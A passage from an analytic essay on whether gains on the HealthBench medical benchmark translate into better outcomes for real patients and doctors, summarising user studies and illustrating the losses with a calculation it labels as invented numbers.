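When GPT-4o received the full description of a case, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. It mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Participants using any of the three models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group, who mostly used search engines and health websites, named relevant conditions more often. Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

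Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants finally listed. Participants therefore chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. A longer list earns more points for coverage, but it may make the choice harder for a layperson.

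Some invented numbers show how these losses dilute a gain. Suppose users supply the key facts 70% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 80% of the time, and users follow it 60% of the time:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 34% of users do the right thing

If better training raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the result rises only to 38%. If the model instead learns to ask good questions, so that it has the key facts 90% of the time, the result is 43% with no gain in medical knowledge. HealthBench rewards asking for missing information, so newer models may well do better with real users than GPT-4o did, but nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford experiment. Repeating it with GPT-4o for one group and a 2026 model for another would test the HealthBench gains far more directly than more rubric scores would.

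Simulated users aren't a reliable substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 61% of cases. Its results also didn't predict which cases real people would find hard. This matters for Baichuan's models, which the developers trained and tested on consultations with simulated patients.

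Doctors also fail to use some of the good advice a model gives. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved their plans. But physicians who used the chatbot sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average and often left out its good recommendations, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. GPT-5.4 is newer than HealthBench, but the study compared it with no AI and not with an older model, so it can't show whether newer models help doctors more. The study graded the doctors' plans with the same kind of rubric as the models', so some of the improvement may again be that the plans were more complete.

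*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was larger and closer to ordinary care. Researchers offered 5,960 US adults using the Google Health app help with preparing for a doctor's appointment, and compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant that led users through set steps. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Users of the assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The study shows that conversation design matters, but feeling prepared does not necessarily mean getting a better diagnosis. The study also compared designs rather than models with different HealthBench scores.

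*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested such a system in a primary care practice. Feasibility studies mainly establish whether a system can work safely alongside normal care. Finding out whether patients recover sooner or avoid harm takes a larger trial with a comparison group. To test whether the gains on HealthBench correspond to better outcomes for patients, that trial would also need a group using an older model.
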